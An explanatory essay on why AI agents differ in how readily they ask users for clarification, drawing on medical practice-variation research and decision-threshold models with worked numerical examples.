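# Why AI Models Differ in How Readily They Ask for Human Input

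## The choice between asking and acting

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a database. People instruct agents in ordinary language and often leave out something the agent needs. The agent can then stop and ask, or guess and carry on. Models differ a good deal in which they do, even on the same task with the same information missing. Health economists have long studied a similar question, why doctors who see similar patients order different numbers of tests, and much of their method also applies to AI agents.

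*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to produce a quarterly report. The agent spends 30 actions building a table before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Suppose the user works for a retailer whose fiscal year starts in February. The first fiscal quarter then runs from February to April instead of January to March, so every total in the report depends on which kind of quarter the user meant.

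An agent that guesses might pick calendar quarters, the more familiar meaning, and produce a report that looks right because the sums are correct for those quarters. If the user meant fiscal quarters, they may discover the mistake only when the figures don't match the accounts, or never. An agent that asks sends one line ("Fiscal or calendar quarters?") and waits. If the user replies within a minute, the question barely delays the report. If the user is in a meeting, the report comes an hour late, and if they wanted calendar quarters all along, the delay didn't improve it.

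The agent could also take a middle course, either by finding last year's report and copying its quarters or by guessing and stating the assumption on the first page, where the user might catch it. Asking is therefore not always the careful choice. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses "selective escalation" to mean the skill of recognising, during a task, that exploring and reasoning will not close a gap and that someone with more context has to.

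Gulati and colleagues measured how agents' success depends on when they receive missing information. They prevented the agents from asking questions and supplied the information themselves at set points in the work. On one set of tool-using tasks where the missing information concerned the goal, agents that received it a tenth of the way through solved 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts (pass@3), compared with 80% for agents that had full instructions from the start. The figure fell to 50% when the information came 30% of the way through, and to 39% when it came 70% of the way through, about the same as for agents that never received it. For a gap like the one in the quarterly report, a late answer may therefore help no more than no answer. However, the samples were small, and information about which data to use lost its value more gradually.

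### Gaps and requests

An underspecified task is one whose instructions leave out, make unclear or contradict something needed to do it as intended. Elfeki and colleagues introduced 1,131 such gaps into 300 previously complete programming and database tasks. In 42% of cases, information was missing, such as in a motor racing question about the number of "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% were ambiguous, such as a request to select "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The rest were contradictory, such as a request for statistics about schools in northern California that then names schools in the south.

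Every one of those gaps matters, because the designers threw out any that an agent could get past by searching or by luck. Everyday gaps vary more in how much they matter. Gulati and colleagues took their tasks from an earlier collection, LHAW, which distinguishes gaps that cause failure, gaps that lead to a valid result nobody wanted, and harmless gaps that an agent can ignore and still succeed. The gap about the retailer's quarters is of the second kind. In a company whose financial year starts in January, the same wording would be harmless and a question about it would waste the user's time. The agent therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether a question is worth asking.

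An agent makes a clarification request when it asks about missing, ambiguous or contradictory information in the task. It makes an approval request when it asks a person's permission for an action it already knows how to take, such as emailing a finished report to the board. An agent escalates when it hands a decision to a person instead of acting on its own answer. An agent that has worked out whether a customer is owed a refund, but doubts its conclusion, might pass the whole case to a member of staff. Researchers use these terms loosely. What Elfeki and colleagues call selective escalation, for example, consists of clarification requests, since the person supplies a fact and the agent keeps the decision.

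These requests have different causes, so counting them together would spoil any explanation of why models differ. Many approval requests come from the harness rather than the model. The harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, context and tools and runs its steps. It can stop before every command that changes a file and show the user a yes-or-no box, regardless of how the model has understood the task. Counting those boxes as questions would make the model seem to ask often, when it might not have noticed any gaps in the task. In the quarterly report example, the user could click "yes" to ten database queries that all covered the wrong months.

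The ask rate, the share of runs in which a model asks a person at least once, also needs careful interpretation. It is the simplest measure of the difference between models. When Gulati and colleagues gave three models from late 2025 the same underspecified office tasks, it ranged from 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But it records only whether a model asked, so a model that asks one pointless question in every run has an ask rate of 100%.

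### Where a model's habits come from

Developers train a model in stages, and any of them can make it more or less ready to ask for human input. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, such as conversations in which an assistant handles a request well. In training on human preferences, people compare several responses to the same request, and developers adjust the model towards the kind those people preferred. In reinforcement learning on scored tasks, a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

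If the score at that last stage counts only whether the repaired program works, a lucky guess scores as high as a good question. Elfeki and colleagues criticize the standard coding benchmarks for this, and they trained a model on a score that directly rewarded good questions. After training, whoever builds the harness can still change how often the agent asks, without altering the model, by adding instructions such as "do not bother the user with minor details."

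### Practice variation in medicine

A similar difference appeared in medicine in the 1930s, in how often children had their tonsils removed. In 1938, J. Alison Glover published a study comparing rates of the operation among schoolchildren in different areas of Britain. The rate was 5.7 per 100 children in Blyth and 1.0 in Cambridge, with Oxford and London in between (Goodman, 2019, *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care*). Across all the areas Glover compared, the highest rate was more than ten times the lowest. According to *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020), the children lived in similar neighbourhoods and had similar illnesses, and Glover attributed the variation to medical opinion.

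The subject then received little attention until Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973) studied all of Vermont in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*. They grouped the state's towns into 13 areas according to the hospital that residents mostly used, and compared admissions, operations, staff and spending per head. Vermont was small, rural and homogeneous, and the data were expected to show people going without care. Bronner and Goodman (2022) recount in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* that the data instead showed large differences between neighbouring areas on most measures. These differences did not seem to follow the population's needs, and the researchers traced them to doctors' uncertainty about when a service was worth using, which no trials had resolved.

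The best-known contrast was again in tonsillectomy rates. *Braveheart*, Mahar's magazine profile of John Wennberg, reports that 70% of children in Stowe had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, compared with 20% in Waterbury, ten miles away. (The Lown Institute's *New study reveals long-term risks of tonsillectomy* gives 60% for the higher figure.) Wennberg's children went to school in Waterbury, but they would have gone to school in Stowe if the family had lived about a hundred yards further north.

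Differences like these are called practice variation, which means differences in how doctors treat or test patients that differences between the patients do not explain. Wennberg (2011), in *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, calls such variation "unwarranted", meaning that neither illness nor the patient's own preference accounts for it. The label can mislead readers into thinking that somebody knows the right rate. The two Vermont towns could not both have been right about tonsils, but their rates alone could not show whether Stowe was operating too much or Waterbury too little. Better evidence did not remove the problem either. Van Munster and colleagues reviewed 21 articles from 12 countries, published over decades in which the criteria for the operation became stricter. They found no sign that the stricter criteria had reduced the variation, although the tenfold gaps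 appeared only in the earliest reports.

A clarification request looks more like a medical test than a treatment such as removing tonsils. *Physician characteristics and organizational factors influencing use of ambulatory tests* (1985), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors vary considerably in how often they order particular tests, and linked heavier use to both the doctor's training and the size of the practice. *Attributing practice variation by its sources*, a study of varicose vein treatment in the Netherlands, notes that researchers have found variation between hospitals, between small regions and between individual doctors of similar expertise. A model works inside a harness rather as a doctor works inside a hospital, so a high ask rate might come from the model or from the harness.

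### A question as a kind of test

A doctor who orders a blood test accepts some expense, delay and discomfort for the patient in the hope of choosing a better treatment. Similarly, an agent that asks what a quarter is accepts a delay and takes up some of a person's attention in the hope of building the right table. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much learning something first is expected to improve a decision, and Gulati and colleagues treat clarification as a special case of it. Information therefore has no value when it could not change the decision. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug whatever the result has no use for the test, and an agent whose report will list sales by month, with no quarterly totals, has no reason to ask about quarters.

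Agents are easier to study than doctors in one respect, because researchers can give several models an identical task and repeat it a hundred times with each. Glover could not send the same child to a surgeon in Blyth and another in Cambridge, so the children might have differed in some way the records missed.

The comparison with medical tests has limits, and the most serious concerns authority. A doctor gets information from a blood test but still needs the patient's consent to operate. An agent can get both information and permission from a single reply. If the user writes back "fiscal, and go ahead and replace last year's file", the first word is information and the rest gives the agent a permission it did not have before. The value of information doesn't account for that permission, since an agent might be certain that the user wants the old file gone and still not be entitled to delete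 it without asking. Reasoning borrowed from medical tests therefore works well for clarification requests but poorly for approval requests.

An agent's question also interrupts someone who was usually doing something else. In earlier research cited by Gulati and colleagues, Adamczyk and Bailey showed that the outcome of a task depends on when an interruption arrives, and Mark and colleagues measured how hard it is to recover from a badly timed one. Elfeki and colleagues observe that an agent with fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the work by hand. Yet in their experiments, as in the sessions where Gulati and colleagues let models ask freely, the human was simulated by software that always replied and had no other work to return to. Such experiments measure the benefits of a question much better than the burden on the person who answers it.

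A surgeon in Stowe who readily removed tonsils affected the children of Stowe, but a popular model carries its habits into millions of conversations, so even a slight tendency to guess recurs wherever people use it. Having so many people use the same few models also makes the causes of these habits harder to find. Studies of doctors can compare hundreds of individuals and look for what those who order many tests have in common. There are only a handful of leading models, and any two from different companies differ in their training text, examples, graders and much else at once. Comparing how often models ask can show that they differ, but gives little evidence of why. An experiment that changes one thing about one model, such as an instruction, a tool or a reward, is usually more informative about causes than another comparison between companies.

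The agent that went ahead with calendar quarters may never have noticed that "quarter" had two meanings. It may have noticed and been confident, rightly or not, that it had picked the correct one. Or it may have had real doubts but a low threshold, which is the estimated chance of being right below which a decision-maker asks instead of acting. An observer would see only that the agent didn't ask, yet each explanation calls for a different remedy. Training or surroundings could have made the agent less likely to notice the ambiguity, made it more confident, or changed its threshold. How much of the difference between models comes from training, and how much from surroundings?

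## The threshold model: when a question is worth its cost

An agent that is unsure what "quarter" means may still be right not to ask, if asking would cause more trouble than the mistake it might prevent. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, made a similar comparison in medicine when they worked out how likely a disease must be before treating it does more good than harm. They started with a doctor who has no more tests to order and must decide whether to treat the patient.

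The doctor can make two mistakes. Let C be the cost of treating someone who doesn't have the disease, and B the cost of failing to treat someone who does (B because the patient misses the benefit). Let P be the probability that the patient has the disease. A doctor who withholds treatment is wrong with probability P, at an expected cost of P × B. A doctor who treats is wrong with probability 1 − P, at an expected cost of (1 − P) × C. The two choices are equally good when

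P × B = (1 − P) × C

and solving for P gives the treatment threshold:

P = C / (B + C)

The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above this threshold, and not when it is below. When missing a case is twice as bad as treating someone needlessly, the threshold is one third. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write Pauker and Kassirer's formula with H in place of C, as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a person without the disease.

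The costs can include pain, risk and lost time as well as money, provided they are all measured in the same units. They also depend on the patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a doctor risks more by withholding treatment from someone severely ill. The threshold for that patient is therefore lower than for someone mildly ill.

### Adding a test

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer gave the doctor a third option, which was to order a test and use the result to decide whether to treat. This produces two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

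*Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, works through an influenza example. An antiviral drug costs $60 and shortens the illness by about a day, a benefit valued at $160. Treating someone without flu therefore wastes $60 (C), and failing to treat someone with flu forgoes a net benefit of $100 (B). Without a test, the treatment threshold is a 60/160, or 37.5%, probability of flu.

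Now suppose the doctor has a rapid test. Its sensitivity (Se), the share of people with flu who test positive, is 75%. Its specificity (Sp), the share of people without flu who test negative, is 95%. Let T be the cost of the test. A doctor who tests and follows the result pays T every time, misses some people who have flu, and treats some who don't. The expected cost is

P × (1 − Se) × B + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp) × C + T

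Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, finds the lower threshold by setting this equal to the cost of leaving the patient untreated, P × B, and the upper threshold by setting it equal to the cost of treating at once, (1 − P) × C. Collecting the terms in P gives:

Lower threshold = ((1 − Sp) × C + T) / (Se × B + (1 − Sp) × C)

Upper threshold = (Sp × C − T) / ((1 − Se) × B + Sp × C)

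If the test costs $10, the lower threshold is 13/78 (about 17%) and the upper threshold is 47/82 (about 57%). The expected costs for three patients show why the doctor should handle them differently.

| Chance of flu | Leave untreated | Test and follow the result | Treat at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.00 | $15.20 | $54.00 |
| 30% | $30.00 | $19.60 | $42.00 |
| 70% | $70.00 | $28.40 | $18.00 |

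Without a test, the doctor would send the second patient home untreated. A positive result raises that patient's chance of flu from 30% to about 87%, well above the treatment threshold, so the test can change the doctor's decision.

The range in which testing makes sense shrinks as the test gets more expensive. If this test were free, the doctor should use it when the probability of disease is between about 4% and 70%. At $26.25 the two thresholds meet at 37.5%, and above that price nobody should have the test. The range also depends on what is at stake. For pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill, *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* used a testing threshold of only 1.8%, set using Pauker and Kassirer's method.

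### From patients to tasks

The agent preparing the quarterly report also has three options: use calendar quarters, ask, or use fiscal quarters. Let P now be the probability that the user means fiscal quarters, B the cost of wrongly using calendar quarters, C the cost of wrongly using fiscal quarters, and T the cost of asking. If the user's answer is always right, sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, and the two thresholds simplify to T/B and 1 − T/C.

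Suppose the user loses 5 minutes to a question and 20 minutes to a report with the wrong quarters, whichever way round the mistake is. The agent should then use calendar quarters if P is below 25%, use fiscal quarters if P is above 75%, and ask if P is in between. If the user would lose 40 minutes when the agent wrongly used calendar quarters, perhaps because the figures would reach the board before anyone noticed, the lower threshold falls to 12.5%. The agent then has to be surer before it uses calendar quarters, but the threshold for fiscal quarters stays at 75%.

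When both mistakes cost the same, the agent needs only one number, the chance that its preferred reading is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule of this kind for an agent that makes a prediction and then either acts on it or escalates to a person. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, c_l the labour cost of involving a person, and c_w the cost of an error, which is larger than c_l. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, since a correct action costs nothing. Escalating costs c_l. The agent should therefore escalate when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which means when

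p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If an error costs four times as much as a question, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, so the agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 75%. The threshold is 50% if an error costs twice as much as a question, 90% if it costs ten times as much, and 98% if it costs fifty times as much. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that for given costs this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent accurately estimates its chance of being right.

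Their rule is about escalation, where the person takes over the decision. It also fits a clarification request if the reply settles the matter and the agent then does the job properly. But the rule treats both costs as fixed and known, and they rarely are. The 5 minutes in the example might be 30 seconds for a user who is watching the agent work, or much more for one in the middle of something difficult.

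### The right threshold with the wrong confidence

An agent with the right threshold can still ask too rarely if it overestimates its chance of being right. In their second theorem, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider an agent that estimates this chance as p + μ when the true chance is p, where μ is a constant error. The agent asks when p + μ is below the threshold, or equivalently, when p is below the threshold minus μ.

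With the 75% threshold, an agent that overestimates its chances by 10 percentage points wrongly goes ahead on every task where its true chance is between 65% and 75%. If its true chance is 70%, for example, it estimates 80% and goes ahead. The expected loss is 6 minutes (30% of 20), when a question would have taken 5. An agent that underestimates its chances by 10 points makes the opposite mistake between 75% and 85%. If its true chance is 80%, it asks a question that takes 5 minutes of the user's time to avoid an expected loss of 4.

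Small biases do little harm because they affect only close calls. If tasks were spread evenly across these probabilities, doubling the bias would quadruple the loss, since the agent would misjudge twice as many tasks and lose twice as much on each, on average. The loss also depends on where the tasks fall. An overconfident agent whose true chance is always either 40% or 95% would make the same choices as a well-calibrated one, so its overconfidence would not harm the user.

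The theorem also makes it hard to explain an agent's behaviour from observation alone. An observer who knew the overconfident agent's actual accuracy would see it start to ask when that accuracy fell to 65%. A perfectly calibrated agent with a threshold of 65% would behave identically. The overconfident agent needs a better estimate of its own accuracy, while the calibrated agent needs a different threshold if an error is really four times as bad as a question. To tell the two apart, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models an outside estimate of accuracy for each case in their experiments.

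### What an answer is worth

The threshold rule is a special case of the value of information. The value of a question is the expected loss from the best action now minus the expected loss from the best action once the answer is in. If the agent is 60% sure that the user wants fiscal quarters, acting now has an expected loss of 8 minutes. A reliable answer would reduce that to zero, so it is worth 8 minutes, and the agent should spend 5 minutes to get it.

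A question is worth nothing if no answer would change the action. For example, if a patient has a 2% chance of flu, a positive result on the flu test raises the probability to only 23%, which is below the treatment threshold of 37.5%. The doctor would withhold the drug whatever the result, so the test would not be worth doing even if it were free.

A question can therefore remove a lot of uncertainty and still have little value. Suppose the agent has no idea which of five colour schemes the user would like for the charts. By the usual mathematical measure, an answer about colours would give more than twice as much information as an answer about quarters, because there are five equally likely options instead of two. An agent that chose its questions by how much uncertainty they removed would ask about the colours first, even though the wrong colour scheme would matter little to the user.

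*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against choosing questions by information gain and introduces REVOIR, a method that estimates the value of a question while the agent is working. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by plausibility. For each candidate question, REVOIR simulates the replies that users with those different intentions would give, revises the weights after each reply, and scores the best action that would follow. It then subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question. The agent asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting immediately.

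The researchers tested REVOIR with simulated users on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who hasn't mentioned preferring non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked. Knowing when to stop asking can't fully explain that gap, because more answers shouldn't hurt an agent that uses them well. REVOIR had also seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it roughly matched the agent that always asked, with one eleventh as many questions. The reduction in questions is therefore better evidence for the method than the higher score.

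### Unreliable answers, searches and corrections

So far we have assumed that the person always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that the user is away and a colleague replies, who is right nine times out of ten. The colleague's answer works like the imperfect flu test, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If nothing else changes, the thresholds under Kohn's formulas are 35% and 65% instead of 25% and 75%. An agent that is 70% sure the user means fiscal quarters should therefore ask the user but not the colleague. Above 90%, asking the colleague is useless even if it takes no time or effort, because the agent's original reading would still be more likely if the colleague disagreed.

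Searching is another kind of test. Suppose the agent can look for last year's report, which takes a minute and has a 70% chance of settling the matter. An agent that is 60% sure could ask at once, which takes 5 minutes, or search first and ask only if the search fails, which takes an expected 2.5 minutes (1 minute plus 30% of 5), so it should search first. If the search had only a 10% chance of success, asking at once would be quicker. In general, searching first saves time when the search takes less time than its chance of success multiplied by the time a question takes.

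A quick search also helps an agent that is already sure enough not to ask. If the agent is 80% sure, going ahead without searching has an expected loss of 4 minutes. If it searches first and acts on its best guess only when the search finds nothing, the expected loss falls to 2.2 minutes. With these numbers, the agent should search whenever it is less than about 93% sure, and ask only if the search fails and it is less than 75% sure. An agent that can open the right folder should therefore search often and ask the user relatively few questions.

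The user might also correct the agent afterwards. If the agent states its assumption on the first page, and the user needs only 4 minutes to spot a mistake and get a new version, an error takes less of their time than a 5-minute question. The agent should then never ask, even if it is only 50% sure. In question-answering tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared a version in which the agent's answer was final with one in which simulated users could correct it. Allowing corrections reduced the total number of clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, for REVOIR but increased it for all the other methods they compared.

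### More than two options

Some instructions call for a refusal instead of an action or a question. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, extends the threshold model to robots that take instructions in ordinary language, where an instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the workshop stocks three kinds of bolt. The robot can execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and Derner assigns a cost to each response in each condition:

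| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Derner presents these numbers as a statement of priorities, not measurements. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a cost of 2 because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. The system estimates the probability of each condition, multiplies the costs by the probabilities, and picks the response with the lowest total.

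Whether a robot should ask about an instruction that is 90% likely to be clear depends on the other 10%. If that is the chance that the instruction is ambiguous, the expected cost is 0.5 for executing it and 0.9 for asking, so the robot should go ahead. If it is the chance that the instruction is unsafe, the expected cost is 2.0 for executing it and 1.1 for asking, so the robot should ask. With these costs, the robot needs to be 83% sure that an instruction is clear when the alternative is ambiguity, and 95% sure when the alternative is danger. A single confidence threshold would get one of these two cases wrong.

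Derner fitted CATWAY to household instructions and then tested it, unchanged, in other settings with three small language models. On the household test, its average cost per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57–0.83 for three simpler approaches, one of which gave the model the cost table and asked it for the lowest-cost action. In the other settings, its cost was lower by a statistically significant margin in about half of the comparisons. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The comparison favours CATWAY somewhat, since it learned from 432 labelled examples that the simpler approaches never saw, and Derner settled on the candidate designs after seeing test results. CATWAY also needs eleven model responses for each decision instead of one.

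Approval requests fit this scheme less easily, because an agent can be certain about an action without having permission to take it. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, keeps permission separate from the probabilities. In its model, the agent has a record of what the user has verifiably authorised and chooses only among actions that the record allows.

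### Regret

Doctors often don't do what the threshold model prescribes. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that few clinicians use it, because its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. One explanation is that doctors also consider how they would feel about being wrong.

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, distinguish regret of omission, felt after failing to give a treatment the patient needed, from regret of commission, felt after giving a harmful treatment. They replace B and C in Pauker and Kassirer's formula with these two regrets. A doctor who would regret a missed case of flu five times as much as a wasted prescription has a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%, instead of the 37.5% calculated from monetary values. This doctor would treat a patient with a 30% chance of flu, while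 a doctor using the monetary threshold would send the patient home. The researchers then combine the regret-based threshold with the original one, weighted by how much intuition drives the decision, and extend the model to testing.

Regret can move a doctor's threshold when nothing about the patient has changed. *Rational decision making in medicine* cites a study by Hemmerich and colleagues in which physicians who had lost a patient while monitoring a small aortic aneurysm operated sooner on the next patient, even where this went against the guidelines. Doctors may also tolerate some regret. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* defines "acceptable regret" as the amount of benefit a decision-maker is willing to lose if the decision turns out to be wrong. A doctor who accepts some regret could skip a test that the formulas narrowly favour.

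These models can explain more than the classic one, but partly because they have more quantities to adjust. With a free choice of regrets and of the weight on intuition, one could fit almost any threshold, so the explanation is convincing only if somebody measures the regrets separately. Tsalatsanis and colleagues had done so for treatment decisions but not yet for tests. Their own example also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the classic calculation had left out a harm patients care about. When they counted only deaths as harms, the classic model recommended a prostate biopsy at the slightest suspicion of cancer, whereas expert guidelines implied a threshold of 48%. When they counted erectile dysfunction after surgery instead, the threshold rose to 21%, which closed much of the gap before they had brought in any regret.

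A mistake can affect the decision-maker differently from the person served, and this distinction is useful for understanding AI agents. It matters even if a model doesn't feel regret. If its training penalised wrong guesses more heavily than unnecessary questions, the model could learn to ask more often than its users would want.

### Different ask rates without error

Under the threshold model, two agents can ask at different rates without either being wrong. Suppose two agents are each 80% sure that their users want fiscal quarters. For the first, a wrong report is four times as bad as asking a question, so its threshold is 75% and it should go ahead. For the second, a wrong report is ten times as bad, so its threshold is 90% and it should ask. A third agent has the same threshold as the second, but it has found last year's report and is 99% sure, so it has no reason to ask. A fourth has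 worked mainly for companies whose financial year starts in January, so it may reasonably start out less sure than the others about what a retailer means, and ask where they would act.

The same reasoning applies to doctors. *Interspeciality Differences in Medical Resource Utilization*, a journal editorial, uses Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds to explain why American internists run up higher costs than family physicians. The editorial argues that a doctor who dislikes risk will probably have a lower testing threshold and a higher treatment threshold, and so order more tests at both ends of the range. But a doctor could also order more tests by overestimating the chance of a rare disease or underestimating the chance of a common one. The same high test count could therefore reflect either different priorities from colleagues or a mistake about probabilities.

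Direct estimates of thresholds can be surprising. In *Do cardiologists have higher thresholds for recommending coronary arteriography than family physicians?* (1987), 235 cardiologists and family physicians judged hypothetical patients with chest pain. The cardiologists required a higher probability of disease before recommending arteriography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and recommended it for fewer patients. The difference in thresholds doesn't show whether the cardiologists knew better when the examination was worthwhile or the family physicians were right to be more cautious.

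Some patterns of asking are hard to defend whatever the costs are. Suppose two tasks have the same error cost and the same question cost, and the user's answer would settle either one. An agent that asks on the task it would get right 90% of the time and guesses on the one it would get right 60% of the time isn't following any single threshold. Its ask rate could still match that of an agent that does the reverse.

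## Why doctors with similar patients order different numbers of tests

Counts of medical tests have the same weakness as ask rates. Suppose one emergency doctor orders a chest scan for 8% of patients and a colleague in the same hospital orders one for 2%. The first doctor may see sicker patients. The two may instead see similar patients, but the first orders a scan even when the risk of disease is lower. Or the first may be worse at telling which patients need a scan, and order more scans to avoid missing anyone who does.

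Several explanations fit the same numbers, so we can't tell from the numbers which is right. Economists call this an identification problem. It matters because the explanations call for different responses. A doctor with sicker patients may be doing nothing wrong. A guideline might help a doctor whose threshold for testing is too low, but it could harm the patients of a less skilled doctor, who needs training or better information.

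Comparing patients of the same age with the same recorded illnesses only partly adjusts for case mix, the make-up of the patients a doctor sees. A doctor can see that a patient is grey and struggling for breath, but these signs aren't recorded in insurance data. If such patients tend to end up with one doctor, the adjusted comparison still wrongly attributes a difference between patients to the doctor.

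### What the results of tests reveal

Researchers can get around this by looking at what the tests found. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) does this for the CT scans that emergency doctors use to look for pulmonary embolism. The scan suits this method because a positive result nearly always leads to a hospital stay and blood thinners, which appear in insurance records, while a negative result gives the doctor little information about what else might be wrong. The doctor who orders the scan also earns nothing directly from it.

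The researchers analysed 1.9 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, between 2000 and 2009. Doctors ordered a scan in 3.8% of visits, and 6.9% of the scans were positive. The tenth of doctors who ordered the fewest scans did so for 1.7% of their patients, and the tenth who ordered the most did so for 8.2%.

In an invented example, Doctor A scans every patient whose risk of embolism is above 5%. Doctor B orders twice as many scans, either because B's threshold is 2% or because B has the same threshold and sicker patients. All patients not listed have a risk close to zero.

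| | Doctor A | Doctor B with a lower threshold | Doctor B with sicker patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at 20% risk | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Patients at 8% risk | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Patients at 3% risk | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Threshold | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Scans ordered | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Share of scans positive | 12% | 7.5% | 14% |

If Doctor B scans more because of a lower threshold, the extra scans go to low-risk patients and the share of positive scans falls, whereas having sicker patients would raise that share. In the Medicare data, doctors who scanned more of their patients found an embolism in a smaller share of scans, so sicker patients can't be the main reason some doctors ordered more. When Abaluck and colleagues simulated giving every doctor the same threshold, the doctors who scanned most had the highest share of positive results.

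The results can also put a number on each doctor's threshold. Let q be a patient's chance of a positive scan, as the doctor judges it, and let τ be the doctor's threshold, so that the doctor orders a scan when q is greater than τ. If the doctor judges risk correctly, then among the patients scanned

share of positive scans = τ + λ

where λ is the average amount by which those patients' risk exceeds the threshold. For patients whom the doctor only just decided to scan, λ is zero, and the share of positive scans is the threshold itself. Economists call these the marginal patients. To find them, the researchers used each patient's age, sex, race and medical history to predict how likely the doctor was to order a scan, and took the tenth of scanned patients with the lowest predictions. Many doctors had too few such patients, so the researchers estimated how λ changes from the other doctors and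 used that to work out the missing thresholds.

The average threshold was 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Some doctors would scan almost anyone with the right symptoms, while others would scan only patients at much higher risk. Little in the doctors' backgrounds predicted their thresholds. Ten more years of experience went with a threshold 0.7 percentage points higher, and doctors in regions with high medical spending had lower thresholds. The ranking of a doctor's medical school, the type of hospital and the state's malpractice laws were not consistently related to the threshold.

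These thresholds can still be read in two ways. A doctor who scans patients at 3% risk may think 3% is high enough to justify a scan, or may think the risk is really 6%. Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that the same ambiguity exists for AI agents, because overconfidence and a low threshold lead to identical behaviour.

Researchers can use the method on an agent's questions too. An agent with a 75% threshold should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 25%, so on its closest calls, about a quarter of the answers should contradict what it would otherwise have done. If only 5% of them do, the agent is behaving as if its threshold were 95%. Researchers can learn what it would have done by rerunning the task with questions switched off, which isn't possible with a patient. They need to focus on the close calls because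 many of an agent's other questions are ones any sensible agent would have asked.

A question can be worth asking even if the answer confirms the agent's guess, just as a scan can be worth ordering even if it finds nothing. At a threshold of 5.6%, about 94% of a doctor's marginal scans find nothing. Whether that is too many depends on the harms and benefits of scanning. Abaluck and colleagues weighed the cost of the scan and treatment, and the risk of bleeding from unnecessary blood thinners, against the value of the lives saved. They calculated that the best threshold was 6.2%. By that standard, 84% of the doctors scanned too readily.

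That 84% is much less certain than the finding that thresholds vary. It depends on how often a scan shows a clot that isn't there, which the researchers set at 4% based on the only study they knew of. At 3%, the share of doctors who scanned too readily falls to 67%, and at 0%, to 10%. It also depends on the value of a life, which they put at $1 million. At $500,000, the best threshold would be 14.3%.

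### Scans for the wrong patients

Even a doctor who accepts a reasonable level of risk before ordering a scan can scan the wrong patients. In the Medicare data, doctors scanned patients with a history of prostate cancer about as often as other patients (3.7% and 3.8%), yet 10.2% of scans were positive among patients with that history, compared with 6.8% among the others. Among patients who had been in hospital in the previous month, almost 20% of scans were positive, about three times the usual share, but doctors scanned these patients only slightly more often than everyone else.

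Doctors made the opposite mistake with patients who had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that causes breathlessness. They scanned these patients more often than others (4.7% compared with 3.6%) and found an embolism less often (5.2% of scans compared with 7.4%). Breathlessness is also a symptom of embolism, so doctors seem to have reacted strongly to visible symptoms and too weakly to the patient's history. The researchers couldn't tell whether doctors didn't know the history, since emergency doctors often work without full records, or knew it and underestimated its importance. Black patients were also at higher risk than others, and doctors scanned them less.

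The doctors' choices implied risk estimates that were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. Abaluck and colleagues simulated two changes. Raising every threshold below 6.2% to that level halved the number of scans and increased the net benefit of scanning by about 60%. Keeping doctors' thresholds but giving each recorded risk factor its proper weight raised the share of patients scanned from 3.8% to 4.3% and more than tripled the net benefit. Poor targeting did over four times as much harm as excessive scanning.

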